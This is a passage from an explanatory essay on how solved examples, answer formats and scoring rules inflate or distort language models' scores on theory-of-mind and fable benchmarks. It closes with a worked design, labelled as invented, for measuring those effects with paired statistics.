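Later results suggest that the sentence alone is less reliable than it was for GPT-4. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser reviewed 58 papers in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) and found that chain-of-thought examples usually help on theory-of-mind tests, while an instruction to reason often doesn't. On the BigToM benchmark, the instruction had mixed effects, but a single worked example improved scores in every condition. On ToMBench, instructions to reason lowered the average score of ten models by 2.1% in English. If prompting models to reason were enough, the instruction should have worked about as well as the example. The example must add something, which could be the step itself or just a clearer idea of how to answer.

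Many newer models reason at length without being told to. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three benchmarks and found that reasoning models weren't consistently better than non-reasoning ones. On HiToM, which tests up to four nested levels of belief, a step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3%. The gain from the prompt may be smaller than this, since the same model scored 69.4% without it in their main comparison. OpenAI's o3 did worse on HiToM the more it reasoned, falling from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest.

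The answer format still affects these models' scores. When Gong and colleagues removed the usual multiple-choice options from HiToM, the reasoning models improved markedly. With the options present, the models had apparently been choosing the one that fitted best instead of working out the answer from the story.

Examples no longer seem necessary for the classic stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini three versions of the Sally-Anne story without examples. All four models answered every question about Sally's belief correctly, and they did almost as well on the Strange Stories described in Case 5. The researchers think that training models to reason has made them more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and hasn't given them a new kind of social reasoning.

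In one exchange, for example, the researchers told Claude, with its reasoning mode switched off, that Jake had himself put toys in a box and labelled it "shoes". Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When they asked "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that Jake knew what he had put inside. The question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong, but it contained no information about Jake's beliefs.

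de Haan and colleagues also wrote seven kinds of altered stories, with two questions for each. All the models failed one kind completely, and on another only GPT-5 got any marks, half of those available. This is a small number of questions. Michal Kosinski, whose own tests had suggested that language models might have theory of mind, made the same objection to an earlier set of altered stories. As Sarıtaş and colleagues recount, he argued that a few failures don't tell us how often a model fails.

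In one of the stories Claude failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because Adu would see the flower after coming back into the room. Claude had reasoned, as in the lasagna and ice-cream examples, that someone who misses an event doesn't know about it, but that doesn't settle the answer here. Examples like those would probably have made the mistake more likely, though Claude made it without any in the prompt.

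## Case 5: story tests in which the type of story predicts the answer

Psychologists sort their test stories into types. In some tests, every story of one type has the same right answer, so a solved example of that type reveals the answer to the others. How much this inflates a score depends on how narrow the types are and whether the test includes control stories with a different answer.

### How psychologists sort the stories

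The false-belief stories of Case 4 are one type, and their usual controls are true-belief stories, in which the character knows the facts.

In a faux pas story, somebody says something hurtful without realising it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Jill, who has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Four questions follow each story. The first asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and the right answer is always "yes". The last asks whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful (in this example, that the curtains were new), and the right answer is always "no".

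The psychologist Francesca Happé published the Strange Stories in 1994. Most of them end with a question about why somebody said or did something. Researchers can sort the stories by that reason, such as a white lie, a joke or forgetting. They can also sort them more broadly into stories about people's thoughts, stories about animals and stories about physical events.

| Type of story | Question | What one matched example gives away |
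|---|---|---|
| False belief about a moved object | Where will she look? | Where she left it |
| Faux pas | Did someone say something they shouldn't have? | "Yes" |
| White lie | Why did she say that? | To spare somebody's feelings |
| Any story about people's thoughts | Why did he say that? | That the reason lies in what somebody thinks, but not what it is |
| Physical event | Why did the alarm go off? | That the cause is physical, but not what it is |

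A matched example gives away more of the answer when the stories are sorted into narrower categories. With an example from the broad class of stories about thoughts, the model still has to work out most of the answer, while an example from the white-lie stories gives it almost all of the answer.

### What copying one example would score

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* includes a test with 22 faux pas stories and 22 controls. In the paper's example, a guest who likes all cakes except apple pie says so to the hosts. This is a faux pas if the hosts have baked an apple pie, but not if they have baked a cheesecake.

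The table shows how a responder that ignores the story and repeats the answer from its single example would do on the question of whether someone said something they shouldn't have. The last column assumes that each control is paired with one faux pas story and that a pair counts only if both answers are right.

| Stories in the test | Example before each question | Stories right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
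| 22 faux pas | A faux pas story | 22 of 22 (100%) | No pairs |
| 22 faux pas, 22 controls | Always a faux pas story | 22 of 44 (50%) | 0 of 22 |
| 22 faux pas, 22 controls | Either type, at random | About 22 of 44 (50%) | About 5 or 6 of 22 (25%) |
| 22 faux pas, 22 controls | The same type as the test story | 44 of 44 (100%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |

As with the notebook stories, matching the example to the type of story defeats the controls, and scoring by pairs doesn't help.

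Real models are more likely to understand some stories and copy on the rest. Suppose a model understands a share *s* of each type and always sees a faux pas example. It gets every faux pas story right, by understanding or by copying, but only the controls that it understands:

> share of stories right = (1 + *s*) ÷ 2
>
> share of pairs right = *s*

A model that understands 60% of the stories would score 80% by the ordinary count and 60% by pairs. Scoring by pairs therefore completely removes the benefit of copying when the example is fixed.

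Scoring a story as correct only if all four answers are right can also make a model look worse than it is. Without examples, GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions about these 44 stories correctly, compared with 55% for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Under the stricter scoring, GPT-4 got 27% of the stories right and the baseline got 30%. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* emphasises that GPT-4 fell below the baseline, but the difference is only one story, 12 compared with 13.

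### A perfect score from a constant answer

When every item in a test has the same correct answer, a model that happens to favour that answer can benefit without seeing any solved example. Strachan and colleagues gave several theory-of-mind tests to 250 people and three models. Meta's LLaMA2-70B did worst of the three models overall, but it beat people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs. GPT-4 did worse than people on that test, mostly because it replied that there wasn't enough information in the story to tell whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark offensive. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

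However, a model that always assumes ignorance would also get both versions right. To check for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael, who used to be an awkward boy who wrote poetry, at a school reunion. She either insults the boy she remembers, asks where the bar is, or asks whether Michael still writes poetry. Only the insult is a faux pas, and the question about poetry implies that she has recognised him. The table shows how often, in per cent, people and models said that somebody had said something they shouldn't have.

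| | Faux pas | Neutral remark | Remark that implies knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6 | 19.3 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71.1 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2-70B gave the same answer to every story. When asked what the speaker knew, it responded differently to faux pas and neutral remarks, but not clearly differently to neutral remarks and ones that implied knowledge. Its perfect score on the original test is therefore weak evidence that it understands other minds. A faux pas example could lead other models to give the same answer to every story too.

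People scored below 100% partly because they read the question differently. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports in its supplement that a sizeable minority answered "no" to genuine faux pas stories, reasoning that a speaker who gave offence unknowingly had done nothing wrong. A responder that copied "yes" from matched examples would have outscored the human participants on these stories.

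The original test also resembled few-shot prompting in that each model read all the stories of a test in one chat, so earlier stories and its own replies stayed in the prompt. GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B did about equally well on early and late stories. GPT-3.5 improved during a test of irony, and it also improved during a second version in which the researchers shuffled the order and used only ironic remarks. In the second version, it could have been settling into the one right answer. But it had also improved when the test included sincere remarks, so it may have been getting used to the task.

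### Controls that share the answer

Some controls don't protect against copying. Half the stories in Strachan and colleagues' false-belief test were true-belief versions, in which the second character moves a different object. The first character's object stays where it was, so that character will look for it there. The right answer is therefore the original place in both the true-belief and false-belief versions.

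As the researchers intended, these controls catch a model that names whichever place the story mentioned last. But a model that had learned from an example to name the place where the owner left the object would score 100% on both versions. The researchers also switched each story between its true-belief and false-belief versions from one session to the next, which stops a model from seeing both in one chat but doesn't change the correct answer. All three models did almost perfectly on this test, and the controls can't rule out that they always named the original place.

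### One example and 200 pairs of stories

BigToM, mentioned in Case 4, uses controls that need the opposite answer. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-4 filled in 200 story outlines, which the researchers used to assemble 5,000 test questions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. A further sentence says whether Noor sees the swap. The model has to choose between two statements of what Noor believes, or between two things she might do next. In the hardest version, the story describes only what Noor does, and the model has to infer what she believes.

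A model gets credit for a false-belief story only if it also gets the true-belief version right. A model that guesses would get credit for 25% of the pairs, and one that always answers that the character missed the change would get none.

Gandhi and colleagues tested each model with no examples and with one. The same example came before every question. It was a false-belief story about Kofi, a fisherman who doesn't see monkeys tear his net, so it matched the false-belief stories but not their controls. The prompt specified the answer format in both conditions, so the example added little information about format. The table gives some of the results from the paper's appendix, as percentages without and with the example.

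| Model and question | False belief | True belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, belief from what the character saw | 82 → 99 | 82 → 61 | 65 → 60 |
| GPT-3.5, belief from what the character saw | 69 → 88 | 81 → 83 | 53 → 73 |
| Claude 1.3, action from what the character saw | 28 → 92 | 98 → 96 | 27 → 88 |
| GPT-4, belief from the character's action | 53 → 85 | 86 → 68 | 40 → 53 |
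| Claude 2, belief from the character's action | 50 → 89 | 75 → 45 | 39 → 41 |

Text-davinci-003 shows the effect of a matched example most clearly. Its score on false-belief stories rose to 99%, which would look like mastery in a test without controls. But its score on true-belief stories fell by more than its false-belief score rose, and it got fewer pairs right than before. If every reply chose one of the two options, the share of pairs in which the model answered both times that the character was unaware rose from 17% to 39%. The model seems to have started giving the example's answer by default.

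GPT-4 changed in the same direction on the hardest questions. Without the example, in 46% of pairs it answered both times that the character knew about the change, and in 13% it answered both times that the character was unaware. With the example, these shares were 15% and 32%. The share of pairs it got right rose by 13 points. Some of that gain may come from favoring one answer less heavily rather than from better reasoning, since a model that strongly favors either answer can get fewer pairs right. Its average score on the two kinds of story rose by only 7 points.

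Claude 1.3 is a strong counterexample. The example raised its score on false-belief action questions by 64 points and barely lowered its score on the controls, so it can't have improved by always treating the character as unaware. Without the example, it had mostly chosen the action that suited the real state of the world. The example may have cued it to take account of what the character knew, or given it the rule that people who miss a change act as before. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

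Gandhi and colleagues write that one example consistently improved performance, but text-davinci-003's results on their own stricter measure are an exception. They also argue that a fair comparison needs an example because the human participants saw one. That is a good reason to include a demonstration, but one false-belief story and one true-belief story would have given similar help without favouring either answer.

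They are more cautious about an example that includes written reasoning. That reasoning also concludes that Kofi's belief stays the same because he doesn't see the damage. GPT-4 got 58% of the hardest pairs right when given this example. The researchers warn that a model can solve most of their test by imitating the reasoning, and they make a similar objection to Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey's result.

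The wording of a story can shift answers in the same way as an example. When the Noor story explicitly states, before the swap, that she believes the jug contains oat milk, models tend to say she still believes it afterwards. In prompts without examples, adding such a sentence cut GPT-3.5's score on true-belief stories from 81% to 35% and raised its score on false-belief stories from 69% to 95%.

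BigToM comes closest to testing matched examples on stories like these, since its example matches only half of the stories. But the researchers didn't repeat the test with a true-belief example. None of the studies discussed here compares matched and unmatched examples in the same format on the same psychological stories.

### Small changes that reverse the answer

Another safeguard is to alter familiar stories so that the usual answer becomes wrong. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* did this to a set of stories by Michal Kosinski in which every character had a false belief. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories, 83.3% when somebody told the owner about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object was on them instead of inside. The older text-davinci-002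 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two changes, respectively.

These percentages come from a test with only 73 items about moved objects. The prompt included one solved example from ToMi to show the models how to answer. The paper calls this example "out-of-domain", but ToMi, the benchmark from Case 4, also consists of moved-object stories. If the example involved a false belief, it could have encouraged the answer that the changes made wrong. Even with the example, some replies didn't follow the format and said "both" or "none of the above".

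The expected answers are also disputable. Strachan and colleagues gave similar altered stories to 757 people, each of whom read one story. Like the GPT models, people often failed when the containers were transparent or the object was in plain view, answering that the character would look where he or she had left the object. GPT-4's scores of zero therefore don't show a clear difference from human readers. The wording may have misled both people and models. In one version, Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him, but the story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

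Altered stories are still useful for detecting a fixed habit, provided that people agree on the answers. The *Clever Hans* paper warns that some prompting methods could reveal the structure of the task to the model, and compares this to the hints that the horse Clever Hans picked up from its owner when it appeared to do arithmetic.

### Strange Stories with open questions

An open "why" question makes copying much harder. In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) tested five models and 30 university students on 34 Strange Stories. Eight were about people's mental states, 12 about physical events and eight about animals. The researchers added six about invented animals so that readers couldn't rely on general knowledge.

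In one of the mental-state stories, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side has hidden its tanks. He expects his captors to think he will lie, so he tells them the truth. The test question is why he did so. A human rater gave two points for an answer that recognised the double bluff, one for saying only that he wanted to save the tanks or mislead the enemy, and none for an answer that missed the point, such as that he was scared.

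The prompt contained an instruction to answer the question and include the reasoning, followed by the story and the question. It had no solved examples, so matched examples can't have affected the results.

If the researchers had used another double-bluff story as an example, it would have given away nearly the whole answer. A white-lie story would also have matched the broad mental-state category, but a model that copied its reason, to spare someone's feelings, would have scored no points here. The example could still have shown the model what kind of explanation gets full marks. In Strachan and colleagues' scoring of the Strange Stories, an answer that explains events without mentioning anyone's thoughts gets only partial credit. A model that understood every story but gave such answers could double its score by learning from one example to mention what the characters think.

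GPT-4o did about as well as the students. Both averaged at least 1.84 out of 2 on every type of story except those about invented animals, on which the students averaged 1.52 and GPT-4o 1.43. The other four models, GPT-3.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3, did worse. They scored lower on mental-state stories than on physical ones, and lower on physical ones than on those about real animals.

The researchers also rewrote every story in two ways. One version removed repeated clues, explicit mentions of mental states and words that signal cause and effect. The other added irrelevant facts, such as that the captured soldier had concussion. GPT-4o's scores didn't drop significantly in either version. Removing clues lowered the three smallest models' scores significantly more than the students', which suggests those models had relied on hints in the text. Babarczy and colleagues group GPT-3.5 with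 these models in their conclusion, but they found no significant difference between the drop in its scores and the drop in the students'.

Irrelevant facts lowered the scores of the students and of every model except GPT-4o. This finding is less secure because an earlier analysis with the same title, by Bujka, Lukács and colleagues, found no significant effect. Both analyses compare the models with three small groups of students, and each group read a different version.

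Multiple-choice versions of the Strange Stories make it easier than open questions do to guess the answer from the type of story. Babarczy and colleagues describe ToMBench as a benchmark that includes 201 new stories modelled on the originals, each with a list of possible answers. GPT-4 came close to human scores on them. This format makes scoring simple, but it also includes the right reason among the options. After a white-lie example, a model could pick the option about sparing someone's feelings without following the story.

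### Fables, where each story has its own answer

Fables are a contrast because knowing that a story is a fable doesn't tell the reader its moral. *MORABLES*, a benchmark by Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), contains 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition. The model has to pick the original moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and gets nothing in return. The moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked.

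One solved example raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 70.4% to 73.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 76.1% to 80.7%. These gains, about 23 and 33 more fables answered correctly, are larger than the variation between repeated runs, and copying the example's moral can't explain them. Marcuzzo and colleagues found that further examples had almost no effect, which suggests that the first one mainly clarified the task.

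It could have done so in several ways. The scoring program took the first thing the model wrote as its answer, so an example that showed a single letter may have prevented some unreadable replies. With the example, only 1% of Llama's replies and none of Gemini's were invalid. The example may also have shown that a moral has to fit the whole plot. Even with the example, the most common mistake was choosing a moral that fitted only the opening.

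The example may also have revealed the style of the right answers, which would be more troubling. The right answers mostly come from old books, whereas a language model wrote two of the four wrong options for most fables. A model that learned to prefer old-fashioned wording could rule out those two options and, by guessing among the other three, score 33% instead of 20%. The effect probably wasn't large, because Llama still chose one of the two model-written options 22% of the time and chose the wrong options adapted from other fables less than 4% of the time.

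Marcuzzo and colleagues also changed the test in ways that again let a model score well by always giving the same answer. In one version, the model judges each proposed moral separately as true or false. Four out of five are false, so a model that always said "false" would score 80%, more than Llama (77.9%) or Gemini (76.0%). In another version, "None of the other options" replaces the right moral in every question, so a model could score 100% by copying that answer from a single example. The models scored between 3% and 30%, because they nearly always preferred one of the wrong morals. About a fifth of the wrong morals GPT-4o chose were ones it had called false in the true-or-false version.

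The researchers then altered the fables themselves. They swapped the animals, added misleading character traits, and put empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact" at the beginning and end. For each addition, they included a wrong answer option that matched it. All the changes together lowered GPT-4o's score from 84.0% to 71.7%. Swapping the animals alone lowered it by less than two points, so the model wasn't simply matching well-known characters to well-known morals.

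Finally, three models wrote morals in their own words, and people rated how well each moral fitted its fable from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.83, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.76 and Llama 3.66. The models had no options to choose from, so they couldn't eliminate wrong answers. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama was more than 10 points in the multiple-choice test, but here it was small compared with the spread of the ratings. Free answers take a lot of work to score, however. A program that measured how similar each moral was to the original agreed only weakly with the human ratings, so it would have marked down many morals that readers thought fitted the story.

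## How to check whether examples are distorting a benchmark

The story tests in Case 5 did not compare matched and unmatched examples on the same stories, but such a comparison is not hard to design. The example here uses an invented benchmark and invented results. The benchmark has 400 short stories, with 100 each about moved objects, faux pas, white lies and broken promises. Every story ends with a yes-or-no question about what somebody knows, wants or feels. The right answer is "yes" for 75 of the 100 stories in each of two types, and "no" for 75 of the 100 in each of the other two, so each answer is right half the time overall.

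### Seven prompts for the same stories

A tester gives the model all 400 stories with each of the prompts below. Each prompt that includes examples has four, taken from a separate pool of stories.

| Prompt | What it adds to the test story and question |
|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing |
| Instruction | The sentence "Answer only yes or no" |
| Trivial | Questions such as "Is ice cold?", two answered "yes" and two "no" |
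| Other type | Stories of a different type, two answered "yes" and two "no" |
| Balanced match | Stories of the same type, two answered "yes" and two "no" |
| Ordinary match | Stories of the same type, three with that type's usual answer and one with the other |
| Reversed match | The balanced match with every answer switched |

The five prompts with examples all include the instruction, so the instruction can't explain any difference between them. The balance of answers also matters, because white-lie examples with mostly "no" answers would push the model towards wrong answers on faux pas stories that mostly need "yes", making matched examples look better than they are. Switching all the answers in a balanced set still leaves two "yes" and two "no" answers, which avoids the problem with answer frequencies in the scrambled-label experiments of Case 1.

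The tester then subtracts one score from another.

| Difference | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction − bare | Stating the answer format | More readable replies, but less room to reason before answering |
| Trivial − instruction | Seeing the format in use | The layout and the effect of a longer prompt |
| Other type − trivial | Seeing realistic stories | Style, difficulty and a cue that the test is about people's minds |
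| Balanced match − other type | Matching the story type | A useful method, relevant facts and hints about the answer |
| Ordinary match − balanced match | Showing how often each answer is right | Differences between the particular stories chosen |
| Balanced match − reversed match | Pairing each story with its right answer | Losing a useful lesson and learning a wrong one |

The MMLU study in Case 3 ran versions of the trivial, other-type and matched prompts. The effect of matching the type is the hardest to interpret, because matched examples can help for good and bad reasons even when their answers are balanced. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this about its own prompts, which include an answered question from the same family as the test question and so may supply facts that bear on it. The study gives the competing methods the same answered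 questions, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show how the model would do without that help.

### Separating readable answers from right ones

Suppose the scoring program can read 60% of the replies to the bare prompt, and 80% of those are right. With the ordinary match, it can read 98%, and 80% of those are also right.

> score = valid-answer rate × accuracy among valid answers
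>
> bare: 60% × 80% = 48%
>
> ordinary match: 98% × 80% = 78.4%

A gain of this kind splits into two parts:

> gain = (change in valid-answer rate × old accuracy) + (new valid-answer rate × change in accuracy)

The first part is 38% × 80%, or 30.4 points, and the second is zero. By this arithmetic, the whole gain is form.

Real scores can be even more misleading. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 0 out of 200 before extra training, although spot checks found correct step-by-step reasoning. A program graded 167 of the tasks by looking for a final line beginning "ANSWER:", which the model didn't reliably write. Any later improvement on that zero would have mixed learning to write the line with learning to do the task. The researchers therefore used a language model to find the answers in the replies the Qwen model gave before the extra training.

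However, this arithmetic can mislead if the unreadable replies came from the harder stories. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), a study of small models that judge other models' replies, gives the same warning about methods that often fail to produce a usable verdict.

The full set of invented results shows how much this can matter. All figures are percentages, and those for prompts with examples are averages over several example sets.

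| Prompt | Valid-answer rate | Accuracy among valid answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 60 | 80.0 | 48.0 |
| Instruction | 98 | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| Trivial | 98 | 68.9 | 67.5 |
| Other type | 98 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| Balanced match | 98 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Ordinary match | 98 | 80.0 | 78.4 |
| Reversed match | 98 | 71.4 | 70.0 |

The instruction makes 152 more replies readable, but only 76 of them are right, no better than guessing. The model had evidently been failing to give a verdict on the stories that were hard for it. Form therefore accounts for 19 of the 30.4 points gained. Showing the model how often each answer is right adds another 7.4 points, and the steps in between add the remaining 4.

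The drop from 80% to 68.4% may also have occurred because demanding a one-word answer can stop a model from reasoning first. To check, the tester can measure accuracy on only the 240 stories with readable replies to both prompts. If it is still 80%, the drop comes from the harder stories. If it is lower, the one-word instruction caused some of the drop, and the tester should let the model reason before it finishes with "yes" or "no".

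Splitting the stories by whether they have their type's usual answer is just as useful. Suppose that when the tester replaces the balanced match with the ordinary one, the score rises from 71% to 88% on the 300 stories with the usual answer but falls from 71% to about 50% on the other 100. The examples have then taught the model to expect a certain answer from each type and to rely less on the story itself. The 100 exceptions serve the same purpose as the control stories in Case 5.

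Testers also have to decide what to do with replies that a program can't read. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) gives credit only if the answer is both right and in the required format, on the assumption that a malformed answer is useless in the intended setting. Like the strict scoring in Case 2, this hides whether a low score comes from wrong answers or bad formatting. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) reports format and content separately. In its first trial, only 22 of 30 replies were entirely valid JSON, but the researchers could read the choices in all 30. In the second, they left out 3 of 40 replies because the choices were unusable. Leaving replies out is acceptable if the report gives the number, but the average then covers only the rest. For the bare prompt above, the tester can at least report that the score would be between 48% and 88% if all the replies were readable.

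### Scores that need no understanding

A responder that ignores the story and copies the most common answer in its examples would score 75% with the ordinary match. With balanced examples it would have to guess and would score 50%. The invented model's 67% with the instruction alone is better evidence of ability than its 78.4% with the ordinary match, because 67% is 17 points above the score for always answering "yes", while 78.4% is only 3.4 points above the score for copying the most common answer.

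Giving the same answer to every question can score well on real tasks, reaching 82.3% on one task in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026). The paper calculates two versions of this baseline, one using the most common answer in a separate part of the data and the other using the most common answer in the test itself. It then compares each model with the stronger of the two baselines, question by question, which is a good practice to copy.

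Other baselines use simple rules about the text. According to *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), two such rules are enough to answer 87% of the questions in ExploreToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark, without tracking anyone's beliefs. One is to answer with the last container in which somebody put the object. Adding a third rule, to answer with the first container mentioned, raises the total to 91%.

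The tester should also remove the story and keep everything else. Without a story, the model has little information to answer from, so if it scores close to 75% with examples matched in the ordinary way, the examples are giving away the type's usual answer. The wording of the question may also give it away, since "Did someone say something they shouldn't have?" clearly belongs to a faux pas story. Running the same test without examples shows how much of the score comes from the question alone.

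Cho and Inoue (2025), in *StaICC*, a set of standard tests for few-shot classification, measure a similar bias from the model's probabilities. They keep the examples, leave the test question empty and calculate the entropy of the model's answer:

> entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of each possible answer. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between "yes" and "no", giving an entropy of 1 bit. A split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47 bits and means that the prompt has biased the model towards one answer before it has anything to judge. Cho and Inoue repeat the test with the question replaced by random words, sampled according to how often they occur in real questions.

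For multiple-choice tests, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) pairs each question with the options from another question. A model that uses the question should then score at chance level. The study's simplest baseline ignores the question and picks the option that was most often right in training. It scores 28.1%, against 25.0% for guessing, so that shortcut gains little.

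A model that scores high with the question removed may still be using some of the skill the test is meant to measure, so the score alone doesn't show that the test is broken. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models can do well from the answer options alone, sometimes by inferring the missing question and then solving it. The paper suggests reading the models' reasoning to tell such cases from shortcuts, such as picking the option that differs in kind from the rest.

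Preventing copying can also create a new clue. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test on data from condensed matter physics, reports that models in early trials sometimes repeated an answer from the examples. It therefore ensures that no example's answer is correct for the test question. Copying no longer earns credit, but if there are few possible answers, a model could learn to rule out those it has already seen, as the models in Case 1 did with the fruit.

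### Draws, orders and error bars

A set of examples may suit a model by chance. Cho and Inoue collected five papers' results for the same model, GPT2-XL, on the same news articles, and reported accuracy ranged from 31.7% to 65.6%. In their own tests, the connecting words in the prompt, such as "Label:", mattered most, while the choice and order of examples had a smaller effect. They propose that everyone use the same wording, examples and order. This makes results comparable, but it can't show whether the chosen set happens to favor some models.

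For the invented benchmark, a tester could use five sets of examples in two orders each. Each of the five prompts with examples would need 10 runs and each prompt without examples would need one, for a total of 20,800 replies per model. The report should give the spread of scores as well as the average. If matching the examples raises the score by 2 points but changing the set moves it by 6, the 2-point difference is weak evidence that matching has an effect.

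Since every prompt uses the same stories, the tester can compare them story by story. Suppose a second model gets 280 stories right with the instruction and 300 with the balanced match, because the examples fixed 40 answers and broke 20. The standard error of the difference is:

> √(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² ÷ stories) ÷ stories = √(60 − 400 ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 1.9 points

Pairing the two scores by story gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points for the 5-point gain. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of stories would widen the interval to between −1 and 11, which includes zero, so the gain could be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practical. Pairing narrows the interval only if roughly the same stories are easy in both runs, which is likely when the same model answers twice.

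Even 400 stories are barely enough. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% requires about 1,250 stories per prompt under the usual formula for independent samples, which the software library *evalci* (2026) provides. Pairing reduces this to about 460, assuming the same rate of fixed and broken answers as above. Differences of 1 or 2 points, like several in the invented results, are too small for a test of this size to detect reliably.

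If the writer turned each plot into several stories, or paired each story with a control, the plot is the independent unit, and the error calculation has to group its stories. It also has to group repeated replies to one story, which the main experiment in Case 4 counted as separate participants. Seven prompts allow 21 comparisons, and about one of them would look significant at the usual 5% level even if there were no real differences. The tester should choose the important comparisons beforehand or correct for the number made, and *evalci* has a function for the correction.

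With many models, the tester can estimate everything together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this with a mixed model, which accounts for some groups of questions being harder than others. This method assumes that questions are equally similar within every group, which may be wrong if some groups are more repetitive. NIST, the US standards agency, demonstrated a similar approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

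Anyone choosing between models also needs to know whether the prompt changes their ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own results, obtained without examples, to those from HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, which uses examples. Three models and 14 benchmarks appear in both. The models ranked differently on four of those benchmarks, all with written answers. On one of the four, where the model must close a sequence of brackets, Llama 2 70B gave no readable answer to any question.

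The evidence that unreadable replies changed the rankings is good for that benchmark but weaker overall. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, and one study used base versions of the Llama models while the other used chat versions. A tester with more models could resample the stories many times and count how often two models swap places. If they swap about as often with the same prompt as between prompts, the change in ranking means little.

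### Comparing the test with other tests

All of these checks use a single benchmark, whereas checking convergent and discriminant validity requires several. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. A model that does well on one should do well on the other, but if scores on both correlate just as strongly with scores on a history quiz, they are no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

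Desai and colleagues applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Among tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, two tests of different abilities ranked the models about as similarly as two tests of the same ability. When the researchers estimated the effects of a shared concept and a shared score format together, format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly. When they distinguished only between tests scored by a language model and all others, the contrast was sharper, and a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings.

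These tests all ran without examples, so the result is about scoring. But the same design, which Desai and colleagues adapt from Campbell and Fiske (1959), would also suit few-shot prompts. A tester could give many models two theory-of-mind tests and two arithmetic tests, each with and without matched examples. The theory-of-mind scores with examples would partly reflect skill at using examples if they correlated more strongly with the arithmetic scores with examples than with the theory-of-mind scores without examples.

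Correlations between tests can mislead. Two good tests may correlate weakly because they use different definitions of a concept, which Desai and colleagues suggest is the case for some safety benchmarks. Scores may also correlate strongly across tests of different abilities, because large models tend to do better at everything.

Kearns tries to deal with this second problem. The thesis uses 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles, and combines two existing methods. Factor analysis, from psychology, explains many scores by a few hidden abilities. Scaling laws, from computer science, predict performance from a model's size. Simplified, the combined model is:

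> ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder
>
> task score = loading × ability + error specific to the task

The loading is how strongly a task depends on an ability. The model transforms the scores first, because accuracy rises with size along an S-shaped curve. The error term matters for few-shot testing because, if one task has a confusing format, that task's error term can account for the lower score, which might otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability.

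In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in scores and tracked model size. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the transformed scores but no information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. This weakens Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size.

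The combined model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the rival method based on scaling laws, and it did better on 12 of 19 tasks. The difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

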